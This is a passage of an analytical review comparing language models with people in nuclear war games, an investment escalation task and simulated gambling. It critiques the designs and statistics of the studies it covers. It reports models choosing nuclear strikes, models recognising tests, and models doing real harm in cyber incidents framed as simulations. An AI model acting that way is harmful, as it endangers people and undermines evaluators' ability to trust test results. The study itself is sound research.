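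### Comparisons with people

No people played Payne's game, and people facing the same scoring might be as stubborn as the rivals in it, which backed down after only 14% or 18% of strikes. History doesn't provide a human comparison either. As Payne points out, no crisis between great powers has ever led to nuclear use, so nobody knows how leaders would behave after a strike.

An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), does have a human baseline. It compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models' responses can be more aggressive.

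That comparison shows how forcefully people and models act in the same crisis. It does not show whether either would regret, defend or try to make up for an attack they had ordered, and the game had no nuclear options. The difference between people and models may also have changed since 2024, because the models tested are now several generations old.

A direct comparison would require people and models to play the same game for several turns after a strike and answer the same questions on every turn. Expert players would be best, since novices might respond differently from models simply because they know less about deterrence.

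### How much depends on the wording

Any such comparison must also establish that a model's answers are stable. Jensen and colleagues tested this for first decisions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a state on whether to hold back, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

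Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both nuclear use (1.9% of its answers) and no escalation (58%).

These rates are far below the tournament's 95%, partly because the 95% is a share of whole games. An average game had two players and about 16 turns, which makes about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one. The tournament's scoring and scenarios probably account for much of the remaining gap. In one scenario, the models were told that success required decisive nuclear action.

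The models often gave different answers when only the order of the options changed. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response.

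The language a model reasons in can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. This may be connected with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons might contain more about their victims, but the result alone can't confirm that explanation. Researchers who compare a model with people are therefore also choosing a language, and perhaps a particular group of people to compare it with.

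Deadlines had the largest effect in the tournament. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause.

None of this measures how a model reacts to its own earlier choice, but studies that try to would need to rule out random variation. A model that picks different options when asked the same question twice might also change course after a strike by chance. Researchers would need to rerun the turn after the strike many times and compare the results with reruns of a matching turn without a strike.

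### Does the absence of horror tell us anything?

Payne was struck by how calmly the models discussed nuclear war. Even GPT-5.2, the most restrained of them, "never articulated horror or revulsion". He suggests this may be because the human taboo against nuclear weapons rests partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, which a model reasoning in the abstract may not fully inherit. He also considers whether the taboo in people seems stronger than it is because it has not yet been tested under enough pressure.

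A simpler explanation is that the models, like people who play war games, knew that nobody would die. A player who destroys a city in a board game does not usually grieve for it. The fear that Payne attributes to Kennedy and Khrushchev came from a real crisis that could have killed them and their families. The models should be compared with people playing the same game, but nobody has done this.

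The game also gave the models little reason to mention horror. They had to assess credibility, forecast a move and justify an action, and the game tracked territory, military power and accidents but not deaths. A military staff officer filling in the same form would probably write with as little emotion.

Researchers could tell the models that the situation is real, but that would help only if the models treated it as real, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. By contrast, in the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic examined, the instructions described a simulation but the systems were real. A model that stays calm in what appears to be a game can therefore still do harm, whether or not its calmness is evidence about feeling.

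If the models had expressed horror, that would have been weak evidence too, like the remorse of a model that plays a general.

The differences between the models are more informative than their shared calm. GPT-5.2 tried to keep its strikes away from cities, while Gemini threatened a full attack on its rival's population centres if the rival did not stop. Both had the same information about whether anyone would die, so the game setting alone cannot explain why only one tried to spare civilians.

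## Putting more money into a failed investment

A model that kept escalating in the nuclear games may simply have been following the scoring, so it is hard to tell how much its own earlier choice mattered. Psychologists study this with a simpler task, in which someone invests in one of two projects, learns that it has done badly, and decides how much more to put into it. Barry Staw introduced the task in 1976, and researchers gave it to a language model in 2025.

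### Staw's two divisions

Staw had 240 students at the University of Illinois play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company wanted to spend an extra $10 million on research and development in just one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The students looked at ten years of figures for both divisions and picked one. The case then jumped ahead five years. The company had another $20 million, which the students could split between the divisions however they liked.

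Staw varied who had made the first decision and how it had turned out. About half the students made it themselves, while the others read that another financial officer had made it. Some students then learned that the funded division had returned to profit while the other had lost even more money, and the rest learned the reverse. Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

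When comparing models with people, the most important difference is between decisions they made themselves and decisions they inherited. The company has spent the same $10 million in both cases, so the spending alone cannot explain why someone would invest more after their own decision failed than after someone else's did.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports Staw's results. Students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money, about $13.0 million, into their original division after a failure, compared with 46.0%, or $9.2 million, after a success. Students who had inherited the decision committed less, especially after a failure.

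We can use Staw's test statistics to estimate how much less. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) lists his F statistics as 14.40 for responsibility, 17.93 for the outcome, and 5.56 for the interaction, which is the extra effect of a choice being both one's own and a failure. If the four groups were the same size, the square roots of these numbers (3.79, 4.23 and 2.36) are proportional to the differences in dollars.

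Among students who had made the first choice, the gap between failure and success was $3.76 million. This corresponds to the sum of the last two numbers, 6.59 units, so one unit is about $0.57 million. The effect of responsibility after a failure corresponds to the sum of the first and last numbers, 6.15 units, or about $3.5 million. Students who inherited a failed investment would therefore have given it about $9.5 million. This is an approximation because the groups can't have been exactly equal.

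### How large the human effect is

Later attempts to repeat the experiment mostly found a smaller effect or none. Dhanda and colleagues recruited 400 people online and used Staw's materials almost unchanged. After a failure, people put an average of $8.41 million into a division they had chosen and $6.99 million into one they had inherited. The difference of $1.42 million is less than half the estimate for Staw's students. It is only about twice its standard error, assuming the groups were roughly equal in size.

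Responsibility made an even larger difference after a success, at $2.47 million. People in this study also gave more money to successful divisions than to failed ones, the opposite of what Staw found. They stuck with their own choices somewhat more than with other people's, but failure did not strengthen this tendency.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers (p = .83). They left out a step from Staw's experiment in which students explained their first choice in writing. The omission could matter if people keep investing partly to stay consistent with reasons they have already given.

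Armstrong and colleagues got the original case from Staw and changed the research budget to one for advertising or product design. In seven comparisons with 365 students, the original division received an average of 54.1% of the money after a failure and 55.2% after a success. All of these students had made the first choice, so the experiments don't test the effect of responsibility. The change of topic might explain the result, but Armstrong and colleagues also cite an earlier study that kept Staw's research budget. Its 96 participants put 46% of the money into their own failed choice, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment. FORRT's entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the failed Polish replication and one other study with mixed results.

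Better evidence for an effect of responsibility comes from a game with real money. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023), 51 people played 100 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer. At each stage, players could bet points to reveal another card or drop out and keep their remaining points. In half of the rounds, the computer made the first bets for them. Players were more likely to keep betting when they had made the first bets themselves.

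People probably do favour their own choices a little, but Staw's more famous finding, that they put more money into a failing division than into a successful one, looks unreliable. So a model that takes money away from a failing division is not clearly behaving differently from people.

The right answer is also unclear, because Staw's case, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, doesn't contain enough information to work out which division would earn more in future. An executive who thinks research takes longer than five years to pay off could reasonably keep funding the division that has done worse. But future earnings don't depend on who made the first decision, so it is still informative to compare responses to one's own choice with responses to an inherited one.

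### Why people keep investing

Staw's explanation was self-justification. Putting more money into the division lets people keep believing that their first choice was sound, and a recovery would show they were right. This predicts that people will invest most when their own choice has failed, as Staw's students did. It fits Dhanda and colleagues' results less well, because people don't need to justify a choice that succeeded.

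Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, offer a simpler explanation. People who chose a division usually preferred it already, while a group who were assigned it includes some who would have picked the other one. The first group may go on giving it more money because of that preference alone. This resembles Chen and Risen's objection to experiments on choice and liking. Doerflinger and colleagues tested the explanation by asking players about their preferences. Preferences affected further betting, but responsibility had an additional effect.

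Sunk cost is a different idea, that people may be reluctant to waste what they have already spent, whoever made the decision. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. 23% kept the ticket they had earned. About a third of this came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In Staw's experiment, sunk cost could explain why people gave money to a failing division, but not why they gave more when they had made the earlier choice themselves.

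People also persist when a project seems nearly complete. This can be sensible. If a bridge needs only one more span, finishing it may cost little compared with its value, whatever the first nine spans cost. We can learn little about this from Staw's case, since a division's research budget has no obvious point of completion.

Another explanation is that people tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain, which may also explain why some gamblers raise their bets after losing. A manager may continue a project because cancelling it would hurt his record, which is rational for him even if it is bad for the firm. People might also continue because they expect to regret quitting just before things improve. Dhanda and colleagues tested this by asking 568 people to imagine a bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. Their study did not reproduce an earlier finding that people were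 more eager to continue when the bet had been their own idea, or when they would find out what they had missed if they withdrew.

### The same decision with o4-mini

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials in four studies with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that is now several generations old. Study 1 repeated Staw's design 2,000 times, 500 for each of the four combinations. In the high-responsibility trials, the model picked a division itself and the researchers then determined whether the choice turned out well or badly, so these trials test how the model reacts to a choice it actually made.

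The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment, in millions of dollars.

| | Own choice failed | Inherited choice failed | Effect of responsibility after failure | Own choice succeeded | Inherited choice succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Staw, 1976) | 12.96 | about 9.5 (estimate) | about +3.5 (estimate) | 9.20 | about 8.4 (estimate) |
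| Online participants (Dhanda and colleagues) | 8.41 | 6.99 | +1.42 | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| o4-mini (Barkett and colleagues) | 4.65 | 5.18 | −0.53 | 14.41 | 14.19 |

After a failure, people in both experiments gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves than to one they had inherited, while o4-mini gave less to its own choice. After a success, the model gave slightly more to its own choice, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .096).

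A difference of half a million dollars out of $20 million is small. Barkett and colleagues report a moderate effect size of −0.54, largely because the model's answers varied far less than people's. The standard deviation after a failure was about $1 million for the model, compared with about $5 million for Dhanda and colleagues' participants. Among those participants, the same difference would have been an effect size of about 0.1.

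A division's past results affected o4-mini's decision far more than they affected the decisions of Dhanda and colleagues' participants. The model based its decision mostly on the latest figures, giving $9 million to $10 million more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly. For the participants, the difference was $2 million to $3 million.

Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". Moving money away from a losing division may well be rational, but a purely forward-looking investor would treat an inherited failure the same as their own. The small negative effect also departs from that standard, in the opposite direction from the effect seen in people.

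The model's different behaviour in the high- and low-responsibility trials may have little to do with its own choice, because the prompts also differed in other ways. In the high-responsibility trials, the model read that senior managers were watching it closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. In the low-responsibility trials, it was a new executive, hired because managers were unhappy with the previous leadership, and the researchers did not hold it accountable for the first investment. A warning about losing one's job could make a model follow recent results more strictly, regardless of who made the first decision. Staw's students had no such warning, but they wrote their names on each page to reinforce their sense of responsibility.

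The choice of division may also have skewed the results. In the low-responsibility trials, the researchers randomly varied which division the predecessor had funded. In the high-responsibility trials, the model chose for itself and might have picked the same division almost every time. If the model tends to give that division more or less money because of its name or early history, the difference could look like an effect of responsibility. The published averages combine both divisions, so they can't rule this out.

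If the model preferred the division it had picked, it should have given that division more money. The usual suspicion about the human results is that they reflect such a preference, but a preference can't explain a result in the opposite direction.

The very low p-values also support a narrower conclusion than they would in a study of 2,000 people. They show that o4-mini would probably give similar answers if someone ran the same prompts again, but not that another model would, or even that o4-mini would if the scenario involved a hospital instead of a company. The inherited version also kept Staw's original dates of 1967 and 1972, which might have helped the model recognise the experiment.

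### What the adviser supported

In Study 2, o4-mini played a consultant to a financial vice-president who had made the first investment alone. The vice-president planned either to put the next $20 million into the same division or to switch to the other one, and asked for advice. The model had no earlier choice of its own to defend, so this study tests how it judges someone else's decision.

In the study by Barkett and colleagues, the model backed putting more money into the same division in only 28 of 1,000 trials, all of them after a success rather than a failure. They report that the model supported escalation in 26% of the 2,000 trials, but that figure also counts support for the plan to switch, which is the opposite of escalation.

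The rest of the results are odd because the model supported switching far more often when the original division had done well (85.8% of trials) than when it had done badly (12.6%). An adviser who follows the figures should do the reverse, and in Study 1 the same model gave successful divisions about 70% of the money. The wording of the question may have confused the model, or the researchers may have counted something other than agreement with the plan as "support". Either way, the 26% is not a usable measure of escalation. The model never backed more money for a failed division, which is consistent with Study 1, but this result depends on the same doubtful measure.

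### Two models deciding together

In Study 3, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money. They were either peers who decided jointly or a vice-president who made the decision and an assistant who could only advise. Every trial involved high responsibility and a failed investment. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 249 of 251 trials with peers (99.2%) and 115 of 249 with a hierarchy (46.2%).

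If this is right, discussion between equals made a model that readily abandoned failed investments almost always stick with them. People can also move to a more extreme position when they discuss a decision in a group, so the result isn't implausible. But the paper never defines escalation in this study. It could mean giving the failed division more than half of the money, more than the other division by some margin, or more than some other amount.

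The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives the average share of money for the Consumer Products division as 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, which are the same figures it gives for the two escalation rates. Their average would be about 0.73, but the paper gives the overall share as 0.487. If 0.487 is correct, the two divisions received almost equal amounts on average.

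A second, more worrying discrepancy is in the test of whether the two versions differed. Barkett and colleagues compared the observed counts with those expected if hierarchy made no difference. They write that about 68 cases of escalation would be expected in each version, but they report 364 cases in total, so the expected number is about 182. The figure of 68 is half the number of trials without escalation, which was 136.

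This may just be a slip in the text. But if the labels in the main result are swapped, peers escalated in fewer than 1% of trials and hierarchies in about 54%, which reverses the conclusion. Barkett and colleagues' chi-square test can't distinguish these possibilities, because swapping the labels doesn't change its result. Their discussion doesn't resolve the question either, since it mentions "rational decision-making observed in Studies 1-3" and then describes near-universal escalation in Study 3. They link to their data, so readers could check the labels.

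Even if the 99.2% figure is correct, it doesn't show that the models were reacting to their own choice. It's unclear from the description who made the first investment, or whether the two models made it together. There were also no trials in which the models inherited the decision or the first investment succeeded. The two models might have put most of the money into the same division even if a predecessor had chosen it, because models in conversation often agree with whatever the other one proposes first.

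### The executive who had championed the division

Study 4 dropped the two-stage design. In 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was declining while its rival was gaining momentum. His stock options depended on the failing division, his reputation and job were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education. The model had to divide $50 million between the two divisions.

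The model gave the failing division an average of 68.95% of the money, or about $34.5 million, and at least 60% in 97.45% of trials. These results resemble strong escalation of commitment, but the model made only the decision that the researchers measured. It had never chosen the division itself, because the persona's past was supplied by the prompt.

This difference may matter less with people. Doerflinger and colleagues describe a large review of human studies in which escalation was similar whether people really made the first decision or merely had it assigned to them. They found this puzzling because real responsibility should have a stronger effect than imagined responsibility. Perhaps people who play an executive also work out how an executive would behave. If so, some of the human evidence has the same weakness as Study 4.

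The persona also had an ordinary reason to favour the failing division, because his stock options were tied to it and more investment might raise their value. A new executive who had never championed the division might give it just as much if he held the same options. The model was also prompted to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and concerns about his reputation and professional identity, which nearly describes the expected result.

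The experiment had no control group without the persona, so the size of the persona's effect is unknown. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an assumed neutral split of 50%, but nothing suggests that o4-mini would otherwise have split the money equally between a declining division and a growing one. In Study 1, it gave failed divisions about a quarter of the money. If it would have done something similar here without the persona, the effect was more than twice the reported 19 percentage points.

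The answers were also strangely uniform. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least a quarter of the trials must have ended at each of these oddly precise figures. The 2,000 trials look like a few answers repeated many times rather than separate judgements.

Study 4 shows that a prompt can make o4-mini behave much less cautiously than it did in Study 1. Whatever the cause, this is relevant to companies that give an agent a detailed character. To test whether the imagined past affects the model's choices, researchers could keep the divorce, the tuition fees and the stock options the same and vary only whether the executive or his predecessor had championed the division.

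### Crediting the same decision to someone else

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, tests 20 models for 30 biases, using 200 scenarios about managers in different industries. In each test, the model separately answers two nearly identical prompts. In the test for escalation of commitment, one prompt attributes a past decision to the model and the other attributes the same decision to someone else, so any consistent difference in the answers should come from that change.

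This test avoids several problems in Barkett and colleagues' studies. It has a comparison group, nothing else about the situation needs to change, and because the scenarios vary, the result is less likely to depend on one famous case. But the model has made no choice in either version, so the test shows what a model does when it reads that it was responsible. Study 4 did this too, but its scenario also included a divorce.

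Malberg and colleagues found evidence of each of the 30 biases in at least some of the 20 models, but that is a low bar, and the models are now old. The study's scores are also hard to compare with Staw's dollar amounts, because each score is the difference between two answers divided by the larger answer. In the simplest version of the formula, answers of 2 and 1 on a seven-point scale produce the same score as answers of 6 and 3, although the second pair is three times as far apart.

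A better experiment would combine the two approaches. A researcher could let a model choose a division, as in Study 1, and then tell it that the investment failed. She would pair each conversation with a new one in which a predecessor had picked the same division for the same reasons, and would include the same warnings about the executive's job. The model's preference for that division would then be much the same in both conversations, so any remaining difference in what it did next would be much better evidence that making the choice had affected its behavior.

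## Raising the bet after a loss

In Staw's investment task, o4-mini moved money away from failing divisions, even those it had chosen itself. Other models have been far less prudent at a simulated slot machine, where researchers looked for loss chasing, or raising the bet after a loss. Loss chasing resembles escalation of commitment, but unlike Staw's task, the slot machine has a clear right answer.

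### Six models at a slot machine

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) reported the experiment in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* The paper's latest version, for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, covers six models. The researchers use "addiction" to mean a pattern of betting and do not claim that a model feels a craving.

Each game started with $100. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average and the best decision was not to play. On every turn the model read its balance and a list of its earlier bets and results, then bet again or stopped. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any amount from $5 to $100 that its balance covered.

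The researchers also varied the prompt by adding or leaving out five pieces of text: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint that there was a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 3,200 games in total.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average rounds with free bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 |
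| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets, partly because it could then lose all its money in fewer rounds. A player with $100 has to lose at least ten $10 bets to go bankrupt, and with fixed bets the models played only two to nine rounds on average. A model that chooses its bets can go bankrupt in one round. About two-fifths of Gemini's bankruptcies (320 of 769) came from a single large first bet, which can't be a reaction to a loss.

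### How the study measures loss chasing

Lee and colleagues built three measures from the bet share, r, which is the bet divided by the balance just before it:

- Betting aggression is the average of r over all bets, counting any r above 1 as 1.
- Loss chasing is the average of max(0, (r₂ − r₁) / r₁), where r₁ is the share of a losing bet and r₂ is the share of the next bet.
- Extreme betting is the proportion of bets with r of at least 0.5.

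Suppose a model has $100, bets $10 and loses. If it bets $10 again, the share of its balance that it bets goes from 10/100 to 10/90, a rise of 11%. If it bets $15 instead, the share goes to 15/90, a rise of 67%. The share therefore rises after a loss even when the bet stays the same, and it rises more when that bet is larger. For a player who loses $30 of $100 and bets $30 again, the rise is 43%.

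After a single loss, the bet share rose by 58% on average when models chose their bet size and by 10% when it was fixed. The 10% must be entirely automatic, because those models couldn't change their bets. But we can't subtract it from the 58% to find how much of the rise was chosen, since models that could choose usually staked more and so had a larger automatic rise.

A second problem is that the formula counts every fall in the bet share as zero, so rises and falls don't cancel out. Starting from a balance of $100, a player who ignored all results and tossed a coin before each round to decide whether to bet $10 or $20 would score about 40% after a loss. The same player would score about 17% after a win, where Lee and colleagues calculated a rise of 28% for the models with free bets. Random variation in bet size can therefore produce the same pattern as the models' results, with a larger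 rise after losses than after wins. The models' figures are higher, but that doesn't establish that the models raised their bets because they had lost.

The measure also leaves out every loss after which the player stopped. A model that stops after nine losses out of ten is scored only on the one after which it kept playing.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge the automatic rise and say they are measuring exposure to risk after a loss. Their published game records should allow a simpler check, which is to compare how often the bet rose in dollars after a loss with how often it rose after a win.

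### Betting again matters more than betting bigger

The researchers tested whether the models went bankrupt only because they could make larger bets. They compared two versions of the experiment with the same maximum bet of $10, $30, $50 or $70. The model had to bet the maximum every time in one version and could bet any amount up to it in the other. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher, depending on the maximum, when the model could choose its bet.

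Some models were less willing to play when they had to bet $70. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of those games and never continued after a first loss. When it could choose a smaller amount, it played every game and always continued. Gemini allows a fairer comparison because it played every game in both versions. It went bankrupt in 20% of games when it had to bet $70 and 62% when it could choose the amount. The bets it chose were smaller on average ($48 against $65), but it played about twice as many rounds. The forced bets averaged less than $70 because a player with less than that left bets the rest.

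These results come from prompts with all five additions. With the plain prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either version, and Gemini went bankrupt less often with free bets at two of the four maximums.

Another experiment, with LLaMA alone, separated the choice of a bet from the chance to change it later.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average bet | Average rounds |
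|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 18% | $67.80 | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | $36.60 | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | $30.90 | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | $31.10 | 15.1 |

LLaMA's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when it could choose a new bet after each round. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting is dangerous because it lets the model chase losses. However, the average bet was smaller in the versions with more bankruptcies. A model that can lower its bet can keep playing after a loss, and continued play is enough to bankrupt it in a game that returns 90 cents on the dollar. Continuing to play after a loss counts as loss chasing only if the term covers more than raising the bet.

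A comparison of LLaMA with Gemma supports the same conclusion. Over all their slot-machine games, Gemma had a higher loss-chasing score than LLaMA (0.31 against 0.17), but LLaMA went bankrupt far more often because it played much longer.

The first two rows of the table come closest to testing whether a model reacts differently to a losing bet of its own. LLaMA continued after a first loss more often when it had chosen the bet amount itself, but it had also bet less and had more money left. As with the investment task, a cleaner test would compare matched games that differ only in whether the model or an earlier player made the losing bets.

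### Targets that move

Gamblers sometimes set a target amount at which to stop and then raise it. Lee and colleagues looked for this in a second game, where models could leave safely or choose among three gambles. All three lost 10% on average, but some offered a small chance of a large prize. When the prompt told models to set their own target, they went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% otherwise. Telling them to maximise reward had no clear effect.

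When instructed to set a target, models raised it during play in nearly half of the games, compared with 11% to 17% without the instruction. Counting only goals the models stated outright, the rates were 25% to 37% with the instruction and almost zero without it. Low rates are expected without the instruction, since a model that has set no target cannot raise one. But the targets clearly failed as stopping points in many games.

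A model may change its target for reasons other than a loss. In one game GPT-4o-mini had $200 and wrote that it would aim for at least $500. In another it had $70 and aimed for $100. Only the second case resembles loss chasing, because there the model cited "the need to recover from the previous loss".

The researchers also searched the models' explanations for phrases such as "win back" and "recover". After losses, this language was more common with free bets in five of the six models. But the search doesn't distinguish between recommending recovery and warning against it. One of the paper's examples of loss-recovery language is an explanation from GPT-4.1-mini that mentions the temptation to bet more after three losses but warns that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds".

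The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models went bankrupt. Among four models that could choose the size of their slot-machine bets, the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of the five additions to the prompt to 59% with all of them. In a separate test with a $70 maximum, explicitly telling the models that the game loses money and that the best choice is to stop at once reduced Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%.

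### Activity inside two of the models

LLaMA and Gemma have public weights, so the researchers could record their internal activity at the moment of each decision. They first removed the part of each measure that the balance and round number explained, then tried to predict the rest from this activity. On the slot machine, the activity accounted for 6% of the remaining variation in loss chasing for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA. For betting aggression, it accounted for 17% for Gemma and 11% for LLaMA. These predictions were weak but better than chance.

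The researchers then used steering, adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. They built the pattern by comparing rounds in which the model bet unusually high for its situation with rounds in which it bet unusually low. Adding the pattern raised bets in both models. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. The pattern they used earlier to predict betting aggression did not change bets in this way.

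In Gemma, the added pattern had a slightly stronger effect after a loss than after a win. But the researchers built the pattern from large and small bets in general, so the result is better evidence of something that controls bet size than of a specific reaction to losing.

### Do gamblers chase losses?

Lee and colleagues took their measures from clinical research on gambling but tested no people. Their measure of chasing also differs from the best-known clinical one. *Does Losing on a Previous Betting Day Predict How Long it Takes* reports that the criterion in the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 is returning to gambling another day to try to recover losses. The models could not do this, because every game began with a new $100. It is still reasonable to look for chasing within a game, since *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling* criticises the manual's definition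 on the grounds that people can also chase losses within a session.

The largest human dataset here suggests that ordinary gamblers rarely raise their stakes after a loss. *Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10.4 million rounds of an online dice game played by 2,713 customers of a gambling company. Players changed their stake after only about 2% of losses and 1% of wins. On average, the stake rose by about half a euro cent after a win and did not rise after a loss. Players were much more likely to stop after a loss than after a win. The only sign of loss chasing was that they made their first move sooner in rounds that followed a loss.

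These players would probably still score positive on Lee and colleagues' measure, because a constant stake is a growing share of a shrinking balance. They also kept playing through many losses. The less involved players averaged 51 rounds per session and won about 19% of them, so a typical session included around 40 losses. LLaMA's long games resemble human gambling in that respect. Chen and colleagues note that some other studies found larger bets after losses and others found smaller ones, so there is no single human pattern for a model to match.

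The nearest human comparison for bankruptcy with freely chosen bets is a coin game in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017). Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 of real money to bet for half an hour on a coin, and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Although the odds favoured the players, 28% went bust and 18 people bet everything on a single flip. In interviews, quite a few thought it best to increase their bets after losses.

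The standard strategy for that game, the Kelly criterion, is to bet a constant 20% of the balance on heads. A player who follows it and loses the first $5 bets $4 next, which would score zero for loss chasing. Many of these players did badly because they bet far too much or too erratically, which is broadly why the models did badly too. But the 28% is not a baseline for the models' 5% to 72%, because people had good reason to keep playing a favourable game.

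In *Should've known better* (Wu, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020), 46 people with a diagnosed gambling disorder and 25 other people chose between two wheels of fortune, in a task much like the regret task described earlier. The people with the disorder were more influenced by regret they might feel later when they chose. But their ratings of how pleased they were depended slightly less on the results, so they didn't simply feel losses more strongly. If a model bets like a problem gambler, we would therefore learn little from that about how it reacts to the losses themselves.

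### The Iowa gambling task

Researchers have compared people and models on the Iowa gambling task. Players repeatedly draw cards from four decks without knowing the odds. Two decks offer large rewards but lose money over time because of their penalties, while the other two offer smaller rewards and make money. Good players learn from their losses to avoid the losing decks.

*Value Sensitivity and Outcome Integration* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,763 Chinese students with three models. Each model played as 48 simulated participants, with and without instructions to reason step by step. Without these instructions, GLM-4-Flash and GLM-Zero-Preview kept repeating the same choices, so the researchers excluded those results. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-Zero-Preview won more than the students overall and about as much as the 48 most successful students. The models chose more consistently,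 while the students were better at combining results from many earlier rounds.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, and also found that models did better than people on this task. Four of the five models reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. But Li and colleagues concluded that models rely more on accumulated past results, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. The two teams tested different models and fitted different equations to the choices, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

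These results show that models can learn from losses when there is a better option to switch to, whereas at the slot machine the only better option is to stop. They don't rule out loss chasing, because players in the Iowa task choose a deck rather than how much to bet.

Li and colleagues also used a task in which players do choose a stake. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on the colour of the box that holds it. People bet about a quarter of their points when the boxes were split six to four, and more when the odds improved. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. So although o4-mini readily abandoned failing divisions, it risked nearly all its points on a bet with a 40% chance of losing.

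### Do models become more careful near bankruptcy?

The slot machine is one of the few controlled tasks in which a model's own choices can lead to a loss it cannot undo, because bankruptcy ends the game. A cautious player would bet less money as the balance fell, or stop.

LLaMA bet a growing share of its balance as the game went on, and the share rose more steeply with free bets than with fixed ones. But the share is misleading near the end because the smallest bet was $5. Any bet counts as extreme for a player with $10 left, and a player with $5 left can only stop or bet everything. Stopping is a clearer sign of caution, and LLaMA failed to stop in time in 72% of its games with free bets.

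When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's internal activity that tracked its balance, its bets rose by an average of 4.6% of the balance. Information about its remaining money therefore seems to lower Gemma's bets, but this doesn't show that the effect grows as the money runs out. Removing the same information from LLaMA made no clear difference.

Nobody has compared these games with a version in which a bankrupt player gets another $100, so we don't know whether the finality of the loss affects the models. Whether a loss is settled can affect how people bet. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Imas in which people bet less after a loss if the money had changed hands, but more if the loss was still only on paper. Researchers could test a model under both of Imas's conditions. They would also need to ask the model something after bankruptcy, because the game ends before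 it can respond to the final loss.

### Newer models

The six models tested on slot machines are small or old by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with people on risky choices. Models trained to reason tended to choose rationally and were unaffected by whether the researchers described a choice as a gain or a loss. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people.

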